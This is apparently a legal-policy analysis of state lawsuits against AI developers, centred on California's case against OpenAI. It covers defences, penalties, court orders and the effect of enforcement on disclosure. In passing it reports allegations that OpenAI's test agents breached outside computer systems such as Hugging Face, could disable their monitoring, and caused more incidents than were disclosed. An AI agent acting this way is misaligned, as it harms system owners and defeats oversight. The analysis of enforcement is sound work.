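- The UCL has no equivalent of SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- The UCL covers statements made before SB 53 took effect, generally going back four years.
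- SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention court orders to change a company's conduct, and such orders seem to be what California wants most.

The penalties suggest the same priority. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum under the UCL would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted each time someone saw a misleading statement as a violation. Under SB 53, a single violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

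SB 53 could still play a part in the case, either through the UCL's ban on unlawful practices or as a separate claim that California asks to add if OpenAI's records reveal a clear violation. Details of the 80 incidents would be especially useful because some of them may fit the law's definition of deception better than the Hugging Face attack does.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI itself said in August that SB 53 should go further and require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. An expert quoted in the same article thought such a rule might also help OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors. The request makes it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the state should not concern itself with the monitoring of internal tests, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke the existing law.

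In early December 2026 the case was less than three weeks old, and California's allegations were untested. A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response was not due until the middle of the month at the earliest. OpenAI could ask the judge to dismiss some or all of the claims by arguing that they fail even if the alleged facts are true. The nuisance claim would be an obvious one to challenge this way, because the judge could decide whether the law covers a threat to computers in general without determining what happened in each of the 80 incidents.

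## Defences based on federal law, free speech and jurisdiction

Besides disputing the facts, an AI developer can argue that a state has no power to bring the case. There are four main arguments for this: federal law displaces the state's law, Section 230 protects online services, the First Amendment protects the developer's speech, and the events took place outside the state. None of these is likely to defeat an ordinary deception claim about a product on sale. The free-speech argument is a much bigger threat to laws like SB 53, which require developers to publish or report information.

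### Which federal measures can displace state law

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. A company that raises it as a defence must show that a valid federal law exists on the subject, and that the state's claim either conflicts with that law or falls within an area Congress has barred the states from regulating.

Federal statutes can preempt state law, and so can regulations if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them. A president's instructions generally can't preempt state law on their own. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice, but the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to.

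Even a federal statute that limits state law may still allow deception cases, depending on its wording. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general wanted to enforce consumer-protection law against misleading advertisements for air fares. The Supreme Court stopped them because Congress had barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers sued under Maine's consumer-protection statute over cigarettes sold as "light". Congress had barred state rules on cigarette advertising "based on smoking and health", but the Court let the suit continue because the smokers' claim relied on a general duty not to deceive.

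### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against what it calls excessive state regulation of AI, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register. The order does not cancel any state law. It mostly gives instructions to federal agencies:

- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
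- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and had to deny some broadband funding to states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC had to explain when federal deception law preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

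The order also told White House advisers to draft a bill preempting state AI laws. The bill had to exempt laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but not general consumer-protection law. However, the order targets "State AI laws" without defining the term, and it would be odd to describe Florida's 1973 consumer-protection statute as one.

The instruction to the FCC is the most serious threat to SB 53, because a valid federal disclosure rule could displace a state one. But the FCC regulates communications, and it is doubtful that Congress has given it power over how companies build AI models. The FCC's deadline also depended on when the Commerce Department published its list, which was due by 11 March 2026 but was still unpublished when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that spring. The instruction to the FTC matters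 less to deception cases, because they seek to stop a company from making false claims and do not require a model to alter truthful answers.

The Justice Department has so far challenged laws written specifically for AI. In April 2026 it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the rules by July. In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with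 Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

A second Justice Department task force, announced in November, instead coordinates the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). There are no public reports of the department asking a court to stop a state deception case against an AI developer.

### Preemption bills in Congress

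Two proposals in 2026 would have gone further than the order. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law.

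In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had passed either proposal. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

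The House wording would probably leave general consumer-protection law in force, because a ban on lying to customers applies to every business and doesn't target AI development. In this respect, the House wording is more like the cigarette law than the airline one. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) suggests otherwise, but the article's summary describes a freeze on state AI development laws. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be much more vulnerable, since they regulate development directly.

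California's case over the Hugging Face intrusion would fall in between. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is a general statute, but the state is using it to seek an order about how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI could argue that such an order regulates AI development as much as a new statute would. The state's claim that OpenAI misdescribed its tests would be safer from this argument than its claim that the tests were unfair.

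In September 2026, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). A federal law could set minimum standards and still let states enforce their own.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

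The accord does not itself bar state lawsuits, because Congress didn't enact it and a voluntary promise is not a federal regulation. It therefore didn't need an exemption for consumer-protection law. A company might cite *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court held that presidential agreements with foreign governments preempted a California law on insurers' Holocaust-era records. But that ruling depended on the president's power over foreign affairs, and the accord is an agreement with American companies about their own conduct.

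The accord could even help the states. If a company publicly promises to hire an outside auditor without intending to, an attorney general can challenge the promise as deceptive.

### Section 230

A company that relies on Section 230, the 1996 federal law on liability for other people's posts, needs three premises:

1. It provides an online service.
2. The state's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
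3. Somebody else provided that information.

The third premise, that someone else provided the information, is false for a developer's own safety statements. If OpenAI writes a help page about parental controls, OpenAI provided the information. The judge in the states' case against Meta made a similar distinction in 2024 when she let the deception claims continue.

Whether Section 230 protects text that a chatbot generates is a harder question. A developer could argue that the user wrote the prompt, other people wrote the training data, and the chatbot only processed what they provided, much as a search engine does. The states can answer that Section 230 protects nobody who is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. The developer's argument is fairly strong when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but weak when it composes a new reply to a teenager who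 is thinking about suicide. In a remark that was not part of a ruling, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing about Google that text composed by AI would fall outside the protection.

In August 2026, shortly before the states' trial against Meta began, a federal appeals court refused to hear an early appeal by the company. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court refused because Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. A company that loses the Section 230 argument before trial therefore usually has to go through the trial before it can appeal, which gives it more reason to settle. Most of the cases against OpenAI are in state courts, which aren't bound by the ruling and have their own rules on when a company can appeal.

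### Punishing a false statement

A developer that raises a free-speech defence to a deception claim must argue that its statement was part of a public debate, not an attempt to sell something, and that the state may not punish honest mistakes in such a debate. States will usually dispute the first point. Under *Kasky v. Nike*, the defence is weak for advertisements and help pages but stronger for frameworks that mainly lawmakers and researchers read.

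SB 53's ban on misleading statements is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than the UCL because it also covers research papers and testimony. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. California could reply that its ban is much narrower, because it covers only material falsehoods on two subjects and excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes.

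### Compelling a disclosure

The state faces a different problem when it orders a company to speak. The company can argue that the First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, that the required disclosure is more than routine information about a product, and that the state doesn't need it badly enough. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply:

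- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It covers purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, as long as they are not unduly burdensome.

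The test a court chooses often decides the case, and that choice has become harder to predict. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has applied strict scrutiny to two other California laws on technology companies. One required social media companies to report on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they reduced them, which seems similar to an AI developer's risk assessment.

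### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI is testing these rules in a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their AI systems. The summary must address 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It argued that AB 2013 unconstitutionally compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

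On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because people could use them to compare AI models. Someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, because later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required too much.

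xAI appealed. It wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, while California argues that the summaries are factual information about a product. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the law in a brief that argued for a relaxed test. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block it temporarily.

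AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the UCL. OpenAI's published summary lists only broad sources, such as public material and information from users. If California accepts summaries that general, xAI will struggle to show that the law exposes its trade secrets, but California will also find it harder to show that the summaries help anyone choose a model.

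### What a climate ruling could mean for SB 53

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a case about climate disclosures that may affect SB 53 more than the xAI case does. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged two California laws. The court made three preliminary findings, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026):

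- The state can probably make large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. These are facts about the company that investors can use, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny.
- It probably cannot make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which are too remote from the company's own business.
- It probably cannot make them publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

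The third finding is the most worrying for SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the climate-risk law required companies to predict uncertain events, such as future lawsuits, and to judge how climate change should influence their business. The court considered those predictions and judgments subjective opinions on a politically contested subject.

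A summary of test results, or a report that a model deceived its developer on a certain date, is much more like a company's own emissions figures. SB 53's assessments of catastrophic risk look more like the climate-risk reports, because developers have to judge the chance of events that have never happened, and experts disagree sharply about them. California's best answer is that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods and thresholds and describe them in its own words. A developer also has to assess what its own product might do, which is closer to a safety warning than to a prediction about the climate.

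California would also need evidence that its rules work. The court accepted studies showing that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where companies had to report them. SB 53 is less than a year old, so there can't yet be a comparable study of it. The nearest equivalent may be the research on breach-notification laws and identity theft, but stolen personal data is a very different problem.

The court rejected California's argument that it needed the disclosures to prevent misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. In a case about SB 53, judgments against AI developers for deception could help provide that kind of evidence, though allegations alone would be much less useful.

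The ruling was split, and further appeals are possible. A lower court must decide whether the lawful parts of the emissions law can survive without the rest. If a court struck down SB 53's risk assessments, it would likewise have to decide whether the incident reporting requirement could survive without them.

### Statements and tests in other states

A developer can argue that a state's courts have no power over it, or that the state is trying to regulate business that takes place elsewhere.

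The first argument is that the state's courts lack personal jurisdiction over the company. Courts in the state where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters can hear almost any claim against it. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it has no real chance of winning this argument against California. Courts in other states can hear a claim only if the company deliberately did business there and the claim is connected to that business. The Supreme Court read the second requirement broadly in *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). It let people injured in Montana and Minnesota sue Ford there over cars that the company had designed, built and first sold elsewhere, because Ford marketed the same models heavily in both states. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions in every state, so Idaho or Florida should have little trouble suing over what it told their residents.

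Florida may have more trouble with its claims against Sam Altman personally. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the state's supreme court held that Florida courts generally can't hear claims against executives personally over what they did outside Florida solely for their company. Fraud and other intentional misconduct are exceptions. Florida's fraud claim names only OpenAI, so the state would probably have to show that Altman misled people intentionally or had his own ties to Florida.

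The second argument relies on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states and which courts have long read as limiting states' power to regulate that trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, but the Court held that effects outside California did not automatically make the law invalid. By the same reasoning, a state can ban false claims to its own residents even if a developer has to change a web page read nationwide.

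States still face limits on what they can punish. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury had ordered BMW to pay millions of dollars for selling repainted cars as new. The Supreme Court overturned the award, partly because Alabama could not punish BMW for sales that were lawful in other states. When calculating penalties, an attorney general should therefore count only statements that reached people in the state or had a similarly close connection to it.

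Orders about testing, such as the halt Arkansas has requested, are riskier because the judge would be controlling research in another state if the tests take place there. Arkansas would have a stronger case if it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from selling inadequately tested models in Arkansas, because that would be closer to California's pork law. California has less of a problem, at least if OpenAI's staff planned and supervised the tests from San Francisco.

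The Commerce Clause argument has been little tested against AI laws so far. The executive order lists it as a ground for challenging them, but Jenner & Block notes that the Justice Department's complaint against Colorado didn't mention the effects of the state's AI law on other states. The business groups also raised the argument against the climate laws, but the November ruling concerned only free speech.

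### Which defences threaten which claims

The table ranks the four defences by how seriously they threaten each kind of claim as of early December 2026.

| Threat | Deception claims | Reporting duties | Nuisance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious | Free speech | Free speech | Limits on out-of-state reach |
| Second | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| Third | Limits on out-of-state reach | Limits on out-of-state reach | Free speech |
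| Least serious | Section 230 | Section 230 | Section 230 |

Free speech is the most serious defence to deception claims only when those claims concern statements in frameworks and research papers. It rarely helps with advertising. It threatens reporting duties far more, because the Ninth Circuit has already found several comparable California laws likely to be unconstitutional. A federal statute could end the states' reporting duties altogether, but Congress has not passed one.

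How these defences rank against nuisance claims depends on who is suing and why. Limits on a state's power to act beyond its borders matter much more to Arkansas than to California. Free speech and Section 230 are irrelevant to a claim about an AI agent breaking into a computer, but OpenAI could raise both against the claim that ChatGPT's conversations are a nuisance. In the federal case against Character.AI in 2025, the judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

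State law may be a bigger obstacle to nuisance claims than any of these defences. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive nuisance and negligence claims by four school districts against Meta, TikTok and other platforms over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. OpenAI will probably cite that decision against California. The attorney general can reply that a school district seeking compensation is in a different position from a state trying to stop a public danger.

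## Penalties, court orders and their effect on disclosure

A state that wins a case over AI safety claims can ask the court to fine the developer, make it give up money, or order it to change its behaviour. California's fines are likely to be small for a company the size of OpenAI, so a well-drafted order could matter more. But enforcement may also lead developers to publish less about safety, because they expect to be sued over what they publish.

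### What each claim can win

In California, the remedies depend on which claim the attorney general proves.

| Remedy | Deception or unfairness (UCL) | Public nuisance | SB 53 violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation | None | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Restitution | Yes | No | Not in SB 53 |
| Surrender of profits | Yes | No | Not in SB 53 |
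| Order to stop or change a practice | Yes | Yes | Not in SB 53 |
| Order to repair the harm | Not usually | Yes | Not in SB 53 |

Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) means giving back money the company took from its victims, a limit the California Supreme Court set in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). Restitution is therefore a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, because the money Hugging Face spent on repairing its systems didn't go to OpenAI.

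A court can order a defendant to give up its profits, known as disgorgement, without identifying the people who lost money. California's *Government Code section 12527.6* allows this in the AG's cases under the UCL and the False Advertising Law, but the court must take into account any penalties and restitution it has ordered. KQED reports that the bill's author cited large judgments that had left victims with little or nothing, including one for $1.1 billion against the for-profit chain Corinthian Colleges. Money recovered under the law goes into a fund to compensate victims.

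California would still have to work out which profits came from the challenged practices. OpenAI has been running at a loss, so it could argue that there were none. The state could reply that the court should look at income from particular products, not the company's overall accounts. But it would be hard to determine how much of that income depended on a claim about sandboxes.

Abating a nuisance can cost far more than the penalties. In California's lead paint case, the trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to make homes safe. The appeal court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. An equivalent order against OpenAI might require it to pay for security checks on systems its agents had entered, which would probably cost much less than removing paint from thousands of homes.

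Other states want similar remedies. Florida also seeks disgorgement from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky accuses Character.AI of misleading parents and children about its chatbots and wants a permanent injunction, penalties and disgorgement from the company.

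### How large the penalties could be

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.002% of that. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

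Under the UCL, the total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. California is suing two defendants and says OpenAI gave the public four main assurances about its tests. The table shows the totals if all four assurances were false and stayed online for a year. The number of ChatGPT subscribers in California isn't public, so the last row uses a round figure of 1 million.

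| What the court counts | Violations by each defendant | Maximum for both | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assurance once | 4 | $20,000 | 13 seconds |
| Each assurance on each day | 1,460 | $7.3 million | 77 minutes |
| Each California subscriber once | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 36 days |

The highest figure is 250,000 times the lowest, although the conduct is the same in every row. ATRA, a business group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, complained about this in the Johnson & Johnson case, objecting that the court counted brochures without evidence that anyone had read them and relied partly on an accountant's estimate of how many had reached the state.

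California judges have kept penalty totals down in two ways. One is to count violations by a less numerous unit. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 17206* (2026) lets district attorneys and some city attorneys seek the same penalties as the AG, and county prosecutors did so against the online retailer Overstock. The company had displayed its prices beside higher "list" or "compare at" prices, which its staff had sometimes calculated with a formula, taken from a different product, or set at the highest price they could find.

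According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v Overstock* (2017), the trial judge considered basing the penalty on the number of Californians who saw the misleading prices, the number of sales made through those pages, or the number of days on which Overstock broke the law. The judge rejected the first two partly because they would have led to penalties of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The judge instead counted days and imposed $3,500 a day until October 2008 and $2,000 a day after Overstock stopped using formulas. The total for more than seven years was $6,828,000.

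Judges can also count every communication but set a low penalty for each. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Ashford University, LLC* (2024), the state had shown that a private university misled prospective students in sales calls. The trial judge set the penalty at $9 per misleading call, under 0.4% of the maximum, for a total of $22 million. The appeal court found that the judge had counted some calls by mistake.

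The closest precedent for a false claim on OpenAI's website is the Overstock case, which concerned prices. At that case's rate of $3,500 a day, the penalty for a year would be about $1.3 million, or 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. To set the penalty per subscriber instead, California would probably need evidence that subscribers had seen the claim, since the courts struck out penalties against Johnson & Johnson where there was no proof of what its sales staff had said. Even with that evidence, the rate used in the Ashford case would bring the penalty to $18 million for 1 million subscribers and two defendants, not $5 billion.

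The judge must consider the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and what the company can afford. The penalty must also comply with the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The California Court of Appeal applied that ban in Overstock's case by considering the company's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, penalties under similar laws and the company's ability to pay. Ability to pay is of little help to a company with $50 billion in revenue, but OpenAI could argue that a per-subscriber penalty was out of proportion to any harm its subscribers had suffered.

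When penalties are counted by the day, the total grows while the state investigates. Overstock complained that prosecutors had let its penalties mount for years. The court noted that the company had known about the investigation since 2007, agreed to delay the lawsuit and continued the practices anyway. An AI developer would have a better argument than Overstock did if an AG had secretly waited for the penalties to build up.

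### What an effective order would require

An order that only bans misleading statements makes repeating them more expensive. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 17207* (2023) sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for intentionally violating a UCL injunction. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a year-long violation could cost up to about $2.2 million. Federal penalties for violating an order can be much larger. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle the FTC's allegations that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

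A more useful order would change what the company does before it publishes a safety claim. Texas made Pieces Technologies explain its accuracy figures or have an auditor substantiate them. Overstock must recheck any comparison price it advertises for more than 90 days, and must explain some of its pricing terms through a conspicuous link. OpenAI could face similar rules for a claim that it monitors all internal tests. Someone would have to check the claim every 90 days and whenever the company changed its test system, and OpenAI would have to state beside the claim whether a person or software does the monitoring.

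The order should also require an incident log. Under its 2019 settlement, Facebook has to document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and send the details to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. An AI order would need an equally clear definition of a loss-of-control incident. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 such incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have hidden more than 50 incidents, or it may have used a broader definition when answering the state. If the log recorded when each incident happened, when staff discovered it and whom they told, the AG could tell which explanation was correct.

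Someone outside the company has to check the log. The FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely advertising end-to-end encryption, and its 2021 order requires an independent assessment of Zoom's security every two years for 20 years. Two years is too long a gap for a company that may release several models in that time. An outside assessor could instead compare a random sample of OpenAI's test runs with the monitoring records every quarter. The assessor, rather than OpenAI, should choose the dates, because OpenAI limited the independent review of the Hugging Face attack to 18 days.

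Facebook's settlement also required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy programme, and he risked personal penalties if a certification was false. An AI executive who had to sign a similar certification would have a strong reason to ask the safety staff whether it was true.

Finally, the order should set deadlines. If an agent breaks into someone else's computer, the company should send the owner a short warning within perhaps 72 hours and a full account later. OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Services Australia.

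OpenAI may argue that it needs no order because it has already fixed its testing. Overstock made a similar argument, since it had started checking its prices every 90 days in 2011, after prosecutors sued. The Court of Appeal allowed the order anyway because the company could otherwise abandon the checks. The court found it harder to decide whether to ban the formulas, which Overstock had stopped using in 2008. It upheld the ban partly because the company still insisted that the formulas were proper. OpenAI would therefore have a better chance of avoiding an order if it admitted which practices were wrong, but its lawyers may be reluctant to do that during a lawsuit.

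### Whether enforcement discourages candour

The main objection to these cases is that they punish the developers that say the most. A company that writes "we use appropriate safeguards" gives an AG much less basis for a case than one that writes "we monitor every test". Companies that disclose incidents also give AGs more evidence to use against them. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring. A competitor's lawyer might read that and advise against publishing anything similar.

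Research on public companies suggests that the worry is reasonable. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 class actions over what companies had told investors and found that the companies generally provided less information after shareholders sued them. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that when states made one kind of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring, companies there responded by publishing more forecasts and more voluntary reports.

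But Houston, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. When legal changes increased the risk of lawsuits, companies issued more earnings forecasts, particularly of bad news. This is probably because shareholders can also sue when a company announces bad news too late, so an early warning offers some protection.

The effect on AI developers' candour probably depends on whether silence is also risky. At present it often isn't, because a developer usually has no duty to disclose an incident that injures nobody. Developers can usually avoid the lawsuits that speaking might bring by saying nothing, so the pessimistic studies may be the better guide.

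Hospitals offer a more encouraging example. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues, 2010) reported that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study covered only one health system, and malpractice claims may have been falling in Michigan anyway. Still, it suggests that admitting a mistake doesn't always lead to more lawsuits, at least when the admission comes with an offer of compensation.

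A fine worth ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue is unlikely to stop the company from lying or scare it into silence. Developers probably worry more about bad publicity, having to hand over internal messages, and private lawsuits that repeat the state's allegations.

Compulsory reporting answers the objection most directly, because silence is then no longer the safe choice. California's SB 53 requires reporting, but only for a few kinds of incident. It also lets developers amend a report after filing, which removes one excuse for waiting until an investigation is complete, and lets members of the public report incidents.

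SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements helps too. Under the UCL, a judge can set a very low penalty for an honest error that the company corrected quickly.

Regulators can also reward companies for reporting themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and fix their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that companies were more likely to report themselves under this policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. Similarly, a US pilot who unintentionally breaks a safety rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to NASA within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

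SB 53 does not explicitly reduce penalties for developers that report their own incidents. An AG could partly address this without new legislation by promising, in a published policy, not to seek penalties over incidents that a developer reports promptly and accurately. The policy should not protect earlier lies about the incident, or developers could mislead the public for months and then escape penalties by confessing just before an AG found out.

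None of this does much about vague promises. Lawmakers would have to require specific ones, as an earlier version of SB 53 did, or customers would have to insist on them in contracts.

### Criticism of the attorneys general

Critics often accuse AGs of seeking publicity to win higher office. That motive could affect which cases they choose, but it doesn't change whether a company's statement was false, and the state still has to convince a judge or jury. Politics can also make AGs too lenient. In 2014 Eric Lipton of the New York Times described how corporate lobbyists used campaign donations and expensive conferences to press AGs to drop investigations or settle on easy terms. As AI companies spend more on politics, leniency may become as serious a problem as publicity-seeking.

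Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* that government enforcers have reasons to pursue large sums even when their offices don't keep the money, because a big total is an easy way to show success. An AG might therefore prefer a $100 million settlement to a $10 million one that also requires a good auditor. With a company as rich as OpenAI, the smaller settlement could well protect the public better.

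State resources are uneven. *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018) studied consumer cases that state and federal enforcers resolved in 2014 and found wide differences between states. A small state can join multistate cases. It can also hire private law firms for a share of any money recovered, as many states did against the tobacco companies. This gives the state experienced lawyers, but they earn nothing from non-monetary settlement terms such as an incident log.

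Multistate cases also raise a question about democracy. Paul Nolette's *Federalism on Trial* (2015) shows how AGs have used them to set national rules for industries such as pharmaceuticals, sometimes going beyond what legislatures had required. A group of AGs could similarly make OpenAI accept testing standards that Congress never approved. Defenders point out that a company can refuse to settle, as ExxonMobil did successfully in New York, but refusing is harder when 40 states are suing instead of one.

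Most of these cases settle, as those against Uber, Blackbaud and Pieces did, so the public often never learns whether the company broke the law. Settlements bring quicker changes and can include terms that a judge might not order, but the states could ask for more in return. For example, an AI developer could publish its incident records with dangerous technical details removed, much as the tobacco companies published their internal documents.

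Delay is the hardest criticism to answer. Overstock knew it was under investigation in 2007 and lost its appeal in 2017. A state can ask for a temporary injunction while a case continues. Florida requested one against OpenAI on 28 September 2026, nearly four months after suing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as still under consideration. A judge must rule on such a request before hearing all the evidence, so a state has a better chance with a modest one. If Florida later lost, an order to preserve test logs and promptly warn the owners of any computers the agents enter would have cost OpenAI little, whereas an order to halt ChatGPT's development could have cost it billions.
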